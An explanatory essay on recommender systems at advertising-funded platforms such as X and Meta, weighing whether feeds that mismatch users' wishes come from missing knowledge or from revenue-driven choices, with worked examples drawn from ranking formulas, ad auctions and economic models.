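# Why advertising-funded platforms show people things they do not want: design choice or unsolved technical problem

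## How platforms choose what to show, and what a mismatch means

Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X charge most users nothing and earn their money by selling advertisers space on users' screens. Each platform has far more posts, videos and products than anyone could look through, so software chooses a few for each person. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) call this software a recommender system and include streaming services, news aggregators, online shops and ad targeting among its uses. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually has no query to go on, so it has to predict what the user would want, mostly from what that user and similar users did before.

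Platforms often show users something other than what they would have asked for. Someone who opens an app to see friends' photographs may get a stranger's argument about politics, followed by an advertisement for shoes they have already bought. "Recommendation asymmetry" is a descriptive label for this mismatch between what a user wants to be shown and what a platform shows them. It is not an established technical term; researchers working on the same problem write about "value alignment" or "attentional agency" instead.

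The mismatch can arise because the platform does not know that something better for this user exists, or because it knows and has a reason to show something else. Better measurement and better models would help with the first problem but would do little about the second.

The two usual ways of finding out what people want can disagree. A stated preference is what a person says they want, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from their behaviour. A user who says in a survey that they would like less celebrity gossip, but opens every gossip story, has a stated preference against gossip and a revealed preference for it. Platforms have enormous records of clicks, likes, comments and viewing time, which the industry calls engagement. They have much less of the other evidence of value, such as survey answers and quality ratings, known as non-engagement signals.

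### How a feed is assembled

X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example. In January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish all the code that selects ordinary posts and advertisements, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The company has released several versions since. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers objected that the January release did little to help outsiders understand how X works. Later releases partly answer that complaint. X published the working ranking weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

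When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first collects candidate posts. X (2026) describes two main sources in the notes that accompany its code. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches the rest of the platform. It converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from muted accounts or contain muted keywords.

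A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then uses the user's recent engagement to estimate how likely the user is to take each of a range of actions on each post. X's notes list fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, sharing, pausing to look, tapping "not interested" and reporting the post. The August code contains about sixty, according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author used AI to help trace the ranking process through the published files.

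The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In the August version, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. Take two invented posts, leaving out the other terms in the sum. If the model gives a holiday photograph a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.01% of a report, its score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.023, or about 0.097. If it gives a provocative opinion a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.02% of a report, that post scores about 0.143. The opinion ranks higher, although this user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it.

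The weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, not counts of what other people have done. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, this means the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and affects the order of posts only if it has a large weight.

After adding up a post's score, the system adjusts it. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. If the provocative opinion above came from a stranger and the photograph from a friend, the opinion would still rank higher, by 0.107 to 0.097. The system also spreads out similar posts. From a few thousand candidates it selects 50 and shows about 35, because a last round of safety checks removes some. A following feed, which contains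 only accounts the user has chosen and usually puts the newest post first, uses almost none of these steps.

A recommender's ranking objective is the quantity it is built to maximize. At X, this is the weighted sum, and people at the company decide what goes into it. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not use predictions of whether a user would pause over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the omission because people cannot help staring at some things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula does include predicted viewing time, at 0.004 per second, so about two minutes of it add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

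The company also keeps changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the latest release, Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. He puts the weight of a like at 0.708, up from 0.5 in the August code. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the "not interested" penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79, even though its own weight grew.

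### How advertisements get in

Stray and colleagues note that even services funded by advertising often use separate recommenders, with different objectives, to select content and ads. An auction that runs while the page loads determines which ads appear.

On Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram among them, the advertiser begins by setting a bid strategy, a budget and a goal, such as purchases or visits to a website; Meta's *Bidding*, a page for developers, describes these settings. When a user becomes eligible to see an ad, the system compares the advertisers competing for that user. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the rule as follows:

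total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

The estimated action rate is the probability that a given user will do what the advertiser is paying for. Suppose one shop bids $10 for a purchase and the system gives this user a 1% chance of buying. Multiplying the two gives 10 cents. A second shop bids $4 with a 4% chance, which gives 16 cents. The second shop wins despite its lower bid, unless the first shop's ad has a quality advantage worth more than 6 cents. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists the same factors and adds that, according to Meta, these auctions run billions of times a day. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar system for ads on other companies' websites, which uses bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

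The last term gives users some protection. Jon Loomer (2025) argues that if money alone decided, rich advertisers with terrible ads would dominate and spoil the experience for everyone. But the protection is limited because, as these sources describe it, the auction only picks the most valuable ad for each place in the feed. A separate decision sets the ad load, which is the number or share of ads among the items a user sees. At X, a separate module inserts the ads after the ranking is finished, and it can move ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside material the company considers safe for brands. The best post for a user can therefore move down the page for a reason unrelated to that user.

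### Push and pull

*Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) gives a way to quantify this conflict. In its model, an agent (the user) wants to spend limited attention on things they value, an advocate wants to influence what the agent sees, and the platform arranges the list.

Advertisers are the obvious advocates, but the model also covers influencers, marketplace sellers and public bodies with a message to spread. Advocates can also reach users through the ordinary ranking. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a paid subscription could double a user's score among people who did not follow them and quadruple it among those who did, according to a reading reproduced in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

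The value of a list to the user is the sum of what each item is worth, discounted by its place:

U = δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ + δ₃u₃ + …

Here u₁ is how much the first item is worth to the user, and δ₁ is how much attention the first place receives. Researchers on search engines commonly use the discount 1/log₂(n + 1) for place n, which gives weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5 for the first three places. The advocate's value, V, has the same form but uses the advocate's own valuation of each item.

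The platform then picks the list that maximises λU + (1 − λ)V, where λ is a number between 0 and 1: the weight it puts on the user. Since the platform cannot see what the user values, it works with expected values, given whatever model of the user it has. Write U_λ for the expected value that the user gets under a given λ, and V_λ for the advocate's. The two measures are

pull = U_λ / U₁  and  push = V_λ / V₀.

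Pull is thus the value that the user gets as a fraction of what they would get if the platform put all the weight on them. Push is the equivalent for the advocate. (The paper states at one point that U_λ falls as λ rises. This must be a slip, since a greater weight on the user cannot make the user's expected value smaller.)

U₁, the denominator of pull, is the value of the best list the platform could build with its present technology and knowledge of this user, rather than the best list that could exist. Pull therefore measures only what the user loses through the platform's choice. A platform that knew almost nothing about its users, but showed them its honest best guess, would have a pull of 100%.

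Wojtowicz and colleagues define no companion measure for what the user loses when the platform does not know exactly what the user values, but their notation can express one. This loss, the knowledge shortfall, is the gap between U₁ and the value of the list that the platform would build for the user if it did know. The choice shortfall is the gap between U₁ and what the user actually gets.

### A worked example

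Suppose a feed has three places, weighted 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The numbers that follow are invented. The platform has identified three posts worth 10, 6 and 4 to a user, and it has an advertisement worth 1 to that user. It also has a fourth post worth 12 to the user, which its models have failed to match to them.

The best list the platform knows how to build puts the three identified posts in order of worth:

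10 × 1 + 6 × 0.63 + 4 × 0.5 = 15.8

Suppose it puts the advertisement first instead. The other posts move down, and the third drops out:

1 × 1 + 10 × 0.63 + 6 × 0.5 = 10.3

With full knowledge and no advertisement, the user would have had

12 × 1 + 10 × 0.63 + 6 × 0.5 = 21.3

The knowledge shortfall leaves 15.8 / 21.3, or 74%, of the ideal value. The choice shortfall leaves 10.3 / 15.8, or 65%, of the feasible value, and this second ratio is pull. Multiplying the two ratios shows that the user gets 48% of the ideal value.

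Either remedy alone would improve the list in this example. If the platform removed the advertisement without learning anything new, the list's value would rise from 48% of the ideal to 74%. If it found the missing post but kept the advertisement at the top, the list would be worth 13.6, or 64% of the ideal. With other numbers, finding the post could easily help more than removing the advertisement, and which remedy would do more on a real platform is an empirical question.

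The role of λ is clearer if we also assign a number to the advertiser's interest. Suppose the advertiser values the top place at 9 and does not care about the other posts. The platform's preferred position for the advertisement then depends on λ as follows.

| Weight on the user (λ) | Place of the advertisement | Value of the list to the user | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | first | 10.3 | 65% | 100% |
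| 0.5 to 0.64 | second | 13.6 | 86% | 63% |
| 0.64 to 0.75 | third | 14.3 | 90% | 50% |
| above 0.75 | not shown | 15.8 | 100% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the ad load is one item in three, but the user's loss ranges from 35% to 10%. The number of ads alone is therefore a poor guide to the user's loss.

This applies even if a platform has no setting called λ. Where separate systems choose posts and ads, the weight is implicit in the ad load, the placement rules and the paid boosts. In economic models of ad-funded platforms, the company chooses the weight based on profit, balancing advertising revenue against the risk that users leave.

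Push does not always leave the user worse off. An advertisement for something the user was about to look for may be more useful to them than any post, in which case the same list suits both the user and the advocate. The two may also care about different things, so the platform can satisfy the advocate on a point that doesn't matter to the user. Some pushes are not commercial. Wojtowicz and colleagues class safety rules that apply to everyone as pushes by an advocate who represents the public, and many people would want a platform to fall short of 100% pull for that reason. A measured choice shortfall is therefore not enough to show that the choice was a bad one.

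Better prediction of the user helps the platform find the missing post, but it also lets advertisers target users more precisely, so it does not automatically benefit the user. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it could increase or decrease pull, depending on whether the new information separates users more by what they value or by what they are worth to the advocate.

### Where the line between knowledge and choice blurs

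The model treats the platform's knowledge as given, but in practice a company decides what to find out. It can choose whether to run surveys, and whether its engineers work on predicting purchases or predicting regret. X's August code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, and a company that never surveyed its users would know less. If a platform is ignorant because it has not tried to learn, the resulting loss is counted as a lack of knowledge even though it comes from a choice. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the platform could have learned, and how much money and effort that would have taken.

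A deeper difficulty is that Wojtowicz and colleagues infer the utilities from behaviour, with the same techniques that platforms already use, and acknowledge that their measures inherit the weaknesses of revealed preference. Attention and well-being seem to diverge in some cases they mention, such as compulsive use and content that is highly engaging but divisive. Some economists go further and model users with inconsistent preferences, who click on impulse and later regret it.

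Suppose that, in the feed without the advertisement, the user always opens the post with an inferred worth of 10 and always regrets it. By the user's own account, the post is worth 2. Pull is still 100% because it is calculated from behaviour. But the list is worth only 7.8 to the user, while the same three posts in a better order would be worth 9.5. This is a knowledge shortfall if the platform has only clicks to go on, but it is a choice if the platform also has survey answers reporting the user's regret and still ranks by clicks.

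## The case that platforms cannot yet tell what users want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform whose only aim was to make its users happy could fill their feeds with things they regret watching. Platforms infer what people want from what they do. In the paper's view this is the basic mistake, and a platform could go on making it under any owner or business model.

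"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl, so even a kind host can guess wrong and make things worse. If the bowl held salad, the host could safely guess that the guest wanted more. A platform has the same problem but far more control over what it offers, because it can search an enormous stock of posts and videos for whatever people consume most.

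### Why longer sessions can mean less welfare

In the model, a user looks through a stream of items, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts first, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing from experience how visits tend to go. Only the reflective self's gains count as the user's welfare.

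Four quantities determine what happens:

- Value, v, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- Span, q, is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- The outside option, W, is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time that one item takes.

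At first the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user carries on until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no value and cost W each. Adding the two phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

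expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1, the span is 0.5 and nothing appeals to the impulsive self. The user then looks at two items and gains 4. The platform can lengthen the visit by raising the span, with content that holds the user's considered interest for longer, or by raising the moreishness, with content that is harder to put down.

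| Average session length | Welfare if the span grew | Welfare if the moreishness grew |
|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 4 | 4 |
| 3 items | 6 | 3 |
| 5 items | 10 | 1 |
| 6 items | 12 | 0 |

At five items, one user is ten times better off than the other, yet the platform records the same session length for both. An experiment comparing two versions of the feed would also mislead the platform, since both kinds of change make sessions longer.

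When the average session reaches six items, moreishness is 0.8 and the visit is worth nothing to the user. If moreishness rises any further, the user quits, and the average session drops from six items to zero after a long period of growth. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare.

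Removing everything moreish would be a mistake too, because people often value the content that grips them. In another of the paper's examples, value rises from 3 towards 4 as moreishness rises from 0 towards 1, and the span stays at 0.5. The user does best at a moreishness of about 0.29, where sessions last 2.4 items and welfare is 4.2, slightly higher than with no moreishness. Sessions are longest at a moreishness of 0.85, where the user sees 7.7 items and gains nothing.

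Engagement can mislead a platform even about a user with perfect self-control. Someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. In the model's terms, the series has a larger span but a lower value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. But a platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether its content meets these conditions.

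Real platforms record much more than session length. X's ranking formula, for instance, includes reports and taps on "not interested", which users might use when they regret what they saw. But most of the record still consists of quick reactions. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues say that the problem "is not technological", since modern algorithms are accurate, but comes from inferring preferences from behaviour that psychological biases affect. A better predictor of clicks would therefore not show whether users want what they click on.

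This is why Kleinberg and colleagues say the problem goes deeper than any one platform's incentives. They point out that a well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser add-on to reorder someone's feed would face the same problem if the add-on could learn only from that person's activity. Their argument establishes that good intentions would not be enough, but not whether any actual platform has them, because the model assumes good intentions.

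### Why asking is difficult

A platform could ask people what they think of its recommendations, but few answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a question about satisfaction on about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of these questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, which is more than three months of viewing for someone who watches 100 videos a day. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that when the film-rating site MovieLens asked its members how much they expected to like films they had not seen, members left 98.8% of 3 million prompts unanswered.

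Users' behaviour is a poor substitute for the missing answers. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), only 48.3% of the short videos that the company's older rules identified as matching a user's interests did so by users' own account. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers, asked users how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Likes, comments, viewing time and other recorded behaviour revealed little about their answers. Behaviour does provide some information, since Li and colleagues found that people who said they were dissatisfied with a video had also engaged with it less than they usually did.

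Timing is another difficulty. Kuaishou's question can appear after seven seconds of a video, or halfway through a shorter one, so it records the user's immediate reaction. Regret may come later, and it may concern the whole evening. A user could truthfully report being satisfied with each of forty videos and still wish they had stopped after ten. If the platform waits until the next day to ask, it gets a more considered judgement, but it then has to work out which of the forty videos caused the regret.

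People may also not know what they want. Kuaishou's questionnaire has an "Uncertain" button for this reason. Ashton and Franklin (2022) discuss preferences about preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a film. Kleinberg and colleagues settle such conflicts by treating what people want on reflection as what they really want. But a tired person who wants forty minutes of nonsense may not be making a mistake, and a platform that always followed people's reflective preferences would serve that person badly.

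*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) suggests a way to separate an item's enrichment, which is what the user really gets from it, from its temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both influence what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but the paper assumes that enrichment counts for more in the rating. Suppose enrichment makes up 30% of a choice and 70% of a rating, and temptation makes up the rest. A documentary has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2, while a reality show has 3 and 8. The user picks the reality show, by 6.5 to 4.1, but would rate the documentary higher, by 6.9 to 4.5. A platform that knew the right weights and each programme's choice and rating scores could calculate its enrichment and temptation.

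Even then, simply recommending the documentary could fail. If the alternative is a phone game that scores 5 as a choice, the user will play the game. One of the paper's authors once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The user would choose a drama that scores 6 for both enrichment and temptation over the game, as long as the platform did not put the reality show next to it. The best recommendation depends on what else the user might do with the time, and platforms have very little information about that. Anwar and colleagues note that their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than feeds like X's, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears.

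### The hope that better AI will close the gap

If platforms don't yet know how to tell what users want, research might solve the problem. Vendrov and Nixon made this case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), addressing effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommender systems to show users what they would choose if they had more information and more time to think.

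Vendrov and Nixon ask why nobody had built such a system if it would be so good for users. They consider three explanations: it isn't worth much money, it is very hard to build, or the solution is a public good, which no company wants to pay for because any other company could copy it. They favour a combination of the last two. They compare the situation to AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition popular. Google neither invented nor funded it, but invested heavily once it had been shown to work. Vendrov and Nixon expected similarly heavy investment once someone showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable.

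They guessed that fewer than 100 people were working on the problem full-time, and that about 100 more could solve a large part of it, perhaps all, within a few years. They acknowledged how speculative this was, and gave about a 30% chance that their picture of the world was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. In 2021 they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was weak, although they did not think their main argument depended on that evidence.

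This case is weakest where it rejects incentives as an explanation, because a better recommender could be worth a great deal to users and much less to a company that advertisers pay. A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender pointed out that Netflix has different incentives because it earns its money from subscriptions. But the same commenter said that even Netflix would have trouble telling what users want. If it recommended what people say they want and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether they had never really wanted Netflix or had misdescribed their tastes. Another commenter, Rohin, worried that people looking back on their viewing would strike out all the "unvirtuous fun" and then abandon the service because it had become dull.

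Vendrov and Nixon had high hopes for language because it lets people convey more about their wishes per second than clicks do. Chatbots have since made this part of the plan much easier to imagine. Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) compares social media to a diner that brings customers any cake they glance at, regardless of what they order, and presents AI as a way for platforms to act on what users say they want. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Pink go further and propose algorithms as "thought partners" that help people work out what they would choose on careful reflection. Mullainathan, who also co-developed the two-selves model, evidently does not regard the problem as permanent.

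*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes an early use of a language model to turn people's viewing histories on a video platform into short descriptions of their interests. Most of the thousands of users surveyed were satisfied with the results. The most common complaints were that the model missed main interests, repeated itself, listed interests people had outgrown, or exaggerated their interest in things they watched only occasionally. Because the descriptions come from viewing histories, a compulsive habit can be listed as an interest. But users can read and correct a description in words, unlike a list of numbers inside a ranking system.

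Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note published in January, has the most detailed picture of a finished system. Its authors want a feed that is engaging in the moment and that people are still glad to have seen weeks later. The software would gather material from many sources, paying for access where necessary, and rate it on several dimensions. It would then build a model of the user from different kinds of evidence:

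- what the user is naturally drawn to
- which items they still find worthwhile a few days later
- which items led them on to other good things, and which led nowhere
- when they would rather have taken a nap or gone for a walk
- what they say in occasional, longer interviews

The sources are deliberately varied because each should guard against errors that would come from optimizing another too hard. Users could also tell the system what they were in the mood for, such as something light but not mindless.

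Forethought thinks a basic version is already possible, and that no single step is too demanding for modern AI. In January it was less sure that the models of the time could do the job reliably, since a complex system fails if its parts fail too often. It concedes that people may struggle to know what they want or to judge afterwards what was useful. It also says that a good system needs plenty of data about long-term preferences, but that people may only supply that data to a system that is already good. To get around this, it suggests interviewing some users in depth, using the interviews to interpret the more easily collected data available for everyone else, and starting with enthusiasts who will tolerate clumsy questions.

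Forethought's view of incentives is less favourable to the platforms than the case so far. It calls incentives a key challenge and is not surprised that advertising-funded services fail to serve their users' best interests. Its two routes to success are add-ons that filter existing feeds and entirely new platforms. It thinks existing companies might resist the add-ons, which would cost them money at least temporarily, and expects them to change only after losing users to healthier alternatives.

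### What companies do with the answers they get

The difficulty of interpreting engagement does not explain why a company keeps relying on it when it could ask users what they want. The companies know that engagement is hard to interpret. Meta calls engagement signals noisy. At TikTok, Deng and Xiong (2024) used in-feed surveys because users give so little negative feedback in other ways. YouTube director Beaupré says that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value" (PPC Land, *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*).

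Platforms can also learn a lot from sparse survey answers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay. In the case above with sessions of five items and a welfare of 1, users would say two items. The three extra items equal p/(1 − p), which gives a moreishness of 0.75. Another test is whether people are less happy after long sessions than after short ones. Both tests need only enough answers to tell whether a change in the feed is helping, not a rating for every video, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. Some tests need no survey. The content is probably moreish if fewer people open the app while those who do stay longer, or if many users leave as soon as the feed suggests a break.

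When users do answer, their answers are informative. On MovieLens, members' guesses at how they would rate films they had not seen had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings they later gave, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.59 for the best of the recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained for comparison. The result rests on 551 guesses by 277 members, and choosing a film allows more thought than flicking through short videos. Still, it is some evidence that people know their tastes well enough to be worth asking.

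A platform may even be able to serve users better without measuring their satisfaction. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) found in a theoretical model that mixing popular items with riskier ones that a few people might love could greatly improve users' welfare with little loss of engagement.

Meta gives only a "modest boost" in the ranking to videos that its survey-trained model expects a user to find interesting. This may be reasonable caution, because more than a third of the videos the model picks out as good matches are not. The choice of survey question is harder to attribute to ignorance. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions: whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched their interests, and whether they would return for more like it. Adding the answer about returning raised the accuracy of predictions of who would come back the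 next day from 78% to 83%, while adding the answer about time well spent left it at 78%. The researchers therefore built their ranking change around the question about returning.

A user's return to a platform is some evidence that they benefit from it, since in the two-selves model people stay away from a platform that makes them worse off. But it is a coarse measure, because a user who gains 1 from a visit and a user who gains 10 both come back. A company that tracks only departures will notice when users leave but miss most of the earlier decline in how much they benefit.

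A company that knew better what its users want would still have to decide whether to give it to them. In the example where value and moreishness rise together, switching from the longest sessions to those best for the user would cut session length from 7.7 items to 2.4. A platform that sold an advertisement with every few items would lose about two-thirds of its advertising space per visit, and users would have to visit about three times as often to make up for it.

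## The case that revenue and weak competition drive the choice

Cooper and Arnao (2025), of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, accept Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip argument that platforms which rank by engagement mistake impulse for preference. But they think platforms keep making this mistake because it makes them money, and that companies facing stronger competition would have stopped.

### Who pays and who can leave

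On this view, a platform that is free to users makes its money from advertisers, so it tries to increase what they will pay. Advertisers want attention, and engagement is a reliable sign of it. Ranking content by predicted engagement therefore suits advertisers, whether or not it suits users.

This would be risky if unhappy users left, but Cooper and Arnao think most of them have nowhere better to go. A large platform attracts new users because so many people are already there, and its users' data helps it target advertisements and find engaging posts. A newcomer starts with neither advantage. Someone who prefers a smaller rival's design may still join the dominant platform to be where everyone else is, which economists call lock-in.

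Some experimental evidence supports this step. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues studied how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, the students benefited from both. The estimated benefit turned negative once the researchers counted the harm that a popular platform does to people who stay off it, and large shares of each platform's active users would have preferred that it not exist. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* points out that a company in this position can raise demand by making it more unpleasant to stay away, without improving its product. A user's return is then weaker evidence that the user benefits from the platform.

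Finally, rivals that also depend on advertising have the same reason to rank by engagement, so other designs go largely unused. One of these, bridging, favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. When Cooper and Arnao wrote, platforms used it to select the notes that add context to posts, but not to rank their main feeds. Platforms do use survey answers, but give them far less weight than engagement. Cooper and Arnao attribute this partly to the small number of answers, which is a concession to the view that platforms lack knowledge.

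TikTok grew very quickly after 2020 by recommending popular posts from across the platform instead of relying on whom the user knew, and YouTube and Instagram responded with similar feeds. This seems to contradict the argument above, but Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok only found a better way to keep people on the app, since its two main measures of success are time spent there and continued use. They describe a market with many platforms that offer tempting content and few that offer content that is better for people.

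This answer explains why a successful newcomer might not help users, but it weakens the claim that newcomers cannot enter the market. It also shifts much of the blame from concentration to advertising, because more competitors like TikTok would presumably not help users either. Nor does it rule out that few people want a salad bar. Cooper and Arnao expect that users would be willing to pay more in total for platforms with different designs, but they do not estimate how much more.

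### Advertising to people who overrate advertisements

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of advertising from that of weak competition by modeling a single platform and then adding a rival. The platform divides each user's time between entertainment and advertisements for a product that suits only some users. It can charge users a subscription, charge the product's maker for advertising, or offer separate plans.

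The advertisements are informative because they are more likely to impress people whom the product would suit, but they also impress some people whom it would not. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they do not realize how carefully the advertisement was targeted at them.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the product has a 50% chance of suiting any given user. The advertisement impresses 60% of the people it would suit and 40% of those it would not, but naive users think it impresses only 20% of the second group. After a good impression, a sophisticated user correctly puts the chance that the product suits them at 60%, and after a bad one at 40%. A naive user puts the chances at 75% and 33%. Since half of all users get a good impression, the average belief among sophisticated users stays at 50%,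 while the average among naive users rises to 54%.

In the model, purchases increase linearly with belief. Advertising to sophisticated users therefore moves purchases from some people to others without increasing the total, so the maker has no reason to pay for it. Naive users buy more on average, so the maker will pay to reach them, and the platform can charge enough for the advertisements to collect the extra profit.

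For example, suppose each user buys (24 × belief − price) units of a product that costs nothing to make. Half the users are naive and see the advertisement, while the other half are sophisticated and subscribe, so they don't see it.

| | No advertising | Advertising to naive users |
|---|---|---|
| Price that maximizes the maker's profit | 6 | 6.25 |
| Maker's profit per user, before paying for advertising | 36 | 39.1 |
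| What a naive user gains from the product | 18 | 15.5 |
| What a sophisticated user gains from the product | 18 | 16.5 |

Naive users lose because they buy too much when the product does not suit them, and because their extra demand raises the price. Sophisticated users pay the same higher price even though they saw no advertisements. The platform can collect up to 3.1 per user from the maker, but it gives up the subscription fees that naive users would have paid. Advertising therefore earns the platform more than subscriptions only if naive users' mistake is profitable enough.

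At the original price, the advertisement would be worth 2.9 to a sophisticated user, who would buy more wisely after seeing it. A naive user expects it to be worth 12 but loses 1. This overestimate is why naive users put up with so many advertisements. In the model, the platform keeps raising the ad load on their plan until they think they would do equally well elsewhere. Both groups then end up worse off than if the platform did not exist.

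If every user understood advertisements correctly, the single platform would sell only subscriptions. It would charge users the full value of its entertainment, so they would gain little, but they would be no worse off than without the platform.

A second platform helps only partly. The two undercut each other's subscription fees until both charge nothing. If advertisements contain too little information to affect demand much, the platforms also show none, and users keep the benefit. Otherwise both platforms show advertisements, with more for naive users, though fewer than under a monopoly. A platform cannot attract naive users by showing fewer advertisements, because these users think the advertisements are good for them. If platforms can also choose how misleading to make each advertisement, they make it as misleading as possible, with or without a rival. Acemoglu and colleagues say their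 results are "not due to lack of competition".

The model therefore supports Cooper and Arnao on advertising more than on competition. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about harmful posts. They model two unequal platforms whose users do not fully consider how such posts affect them. In their model, competition never produces the best outcome for users. When people leave the dominant platform, outcomes can get worse because the platforms respond by showing more harmful content.

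In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, all the entertainment on the platform is equally good, so the order of posts plays no role. The mismatch between what users want and what they get comes from too many advertisements and the purchases that follow. They do not estimate how many real users are naive, or how badly those users misjudge what they see. Their mechanism also requires naive users to become too optimistic about products, which is plausible, since nobody would pay for advertisements that made people too pessimistic. They show that a high enough flat tax on advertising revenue would improve welfare, even though it would give the platform no new information about its users.

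### Why a shop might blur its recommendations

A retail platform can profit from poor matches even if shoppers fully understand how the platform works. *Information Design of Online Platforms* (Ke, Lin and Lu, 2023) models a platform that decides how much to reveal to a shopper and to sellers about which product suits that shopper. The sellers then set their prices and bid for a prominent position in an auction held for that one shopper. Checking the prominent product takes the shopper no time or effort, but checking any other product does.

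The platform aims to show shoppers products that suit them, because good matches lead to sales, but it also aims to get sellers to bid. These aims conflict. If the platform tells every seller which product suits the shopper, the sellers of other products have no reason to bid.

A much simpler version with numbers shows the conflict. Suppose a shop offers two products and knows that exactly one suits a certain shopper. On each sale, the shop earns a $2 commission and the seller keeps $10. The shopper looks only at the prominent product and buys it if it suits. The auction winner pays the losing seller's bid. The shop announces which product it recommends, and everyone knows how often its recommendations are right.

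| How often the recommendation is right | Expected commission | Auction revenue | Shop's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $2.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% of the time | $1.50 | $2.50 | $4.00 |
| 50% of the time | $1.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |

When the recommendation is always right, the other seller bids nothing, so the winner gets the position for free. When it is right half the time, each seller has an even chance of making $10 from the position and bids $5. The shop triples its revenue by making its recommendations right only half the time.

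In every row, the shop knows which product suits the shopper, so the knowledge shortfall, as defined earlier, is zero. Yet pull falls from 100% to 50%. Better data and models would change nothing, because the shop is choosing not to pass on what it knows.

In the full model of *Information Design of Online Platforms*, shoppers can look further and sellers can adjust their prices. The platform profits most by limiting how much shoppers search and mixing the matched product with a long tail of unmatched ones. Janssen, Jungbauer and colleagues (2025) find a related strategy in a model of product search. The platform puts what it considers the best products in the sponsored positions and makes the ordinary results less informative, which raises revenue from both auctions and commissions.

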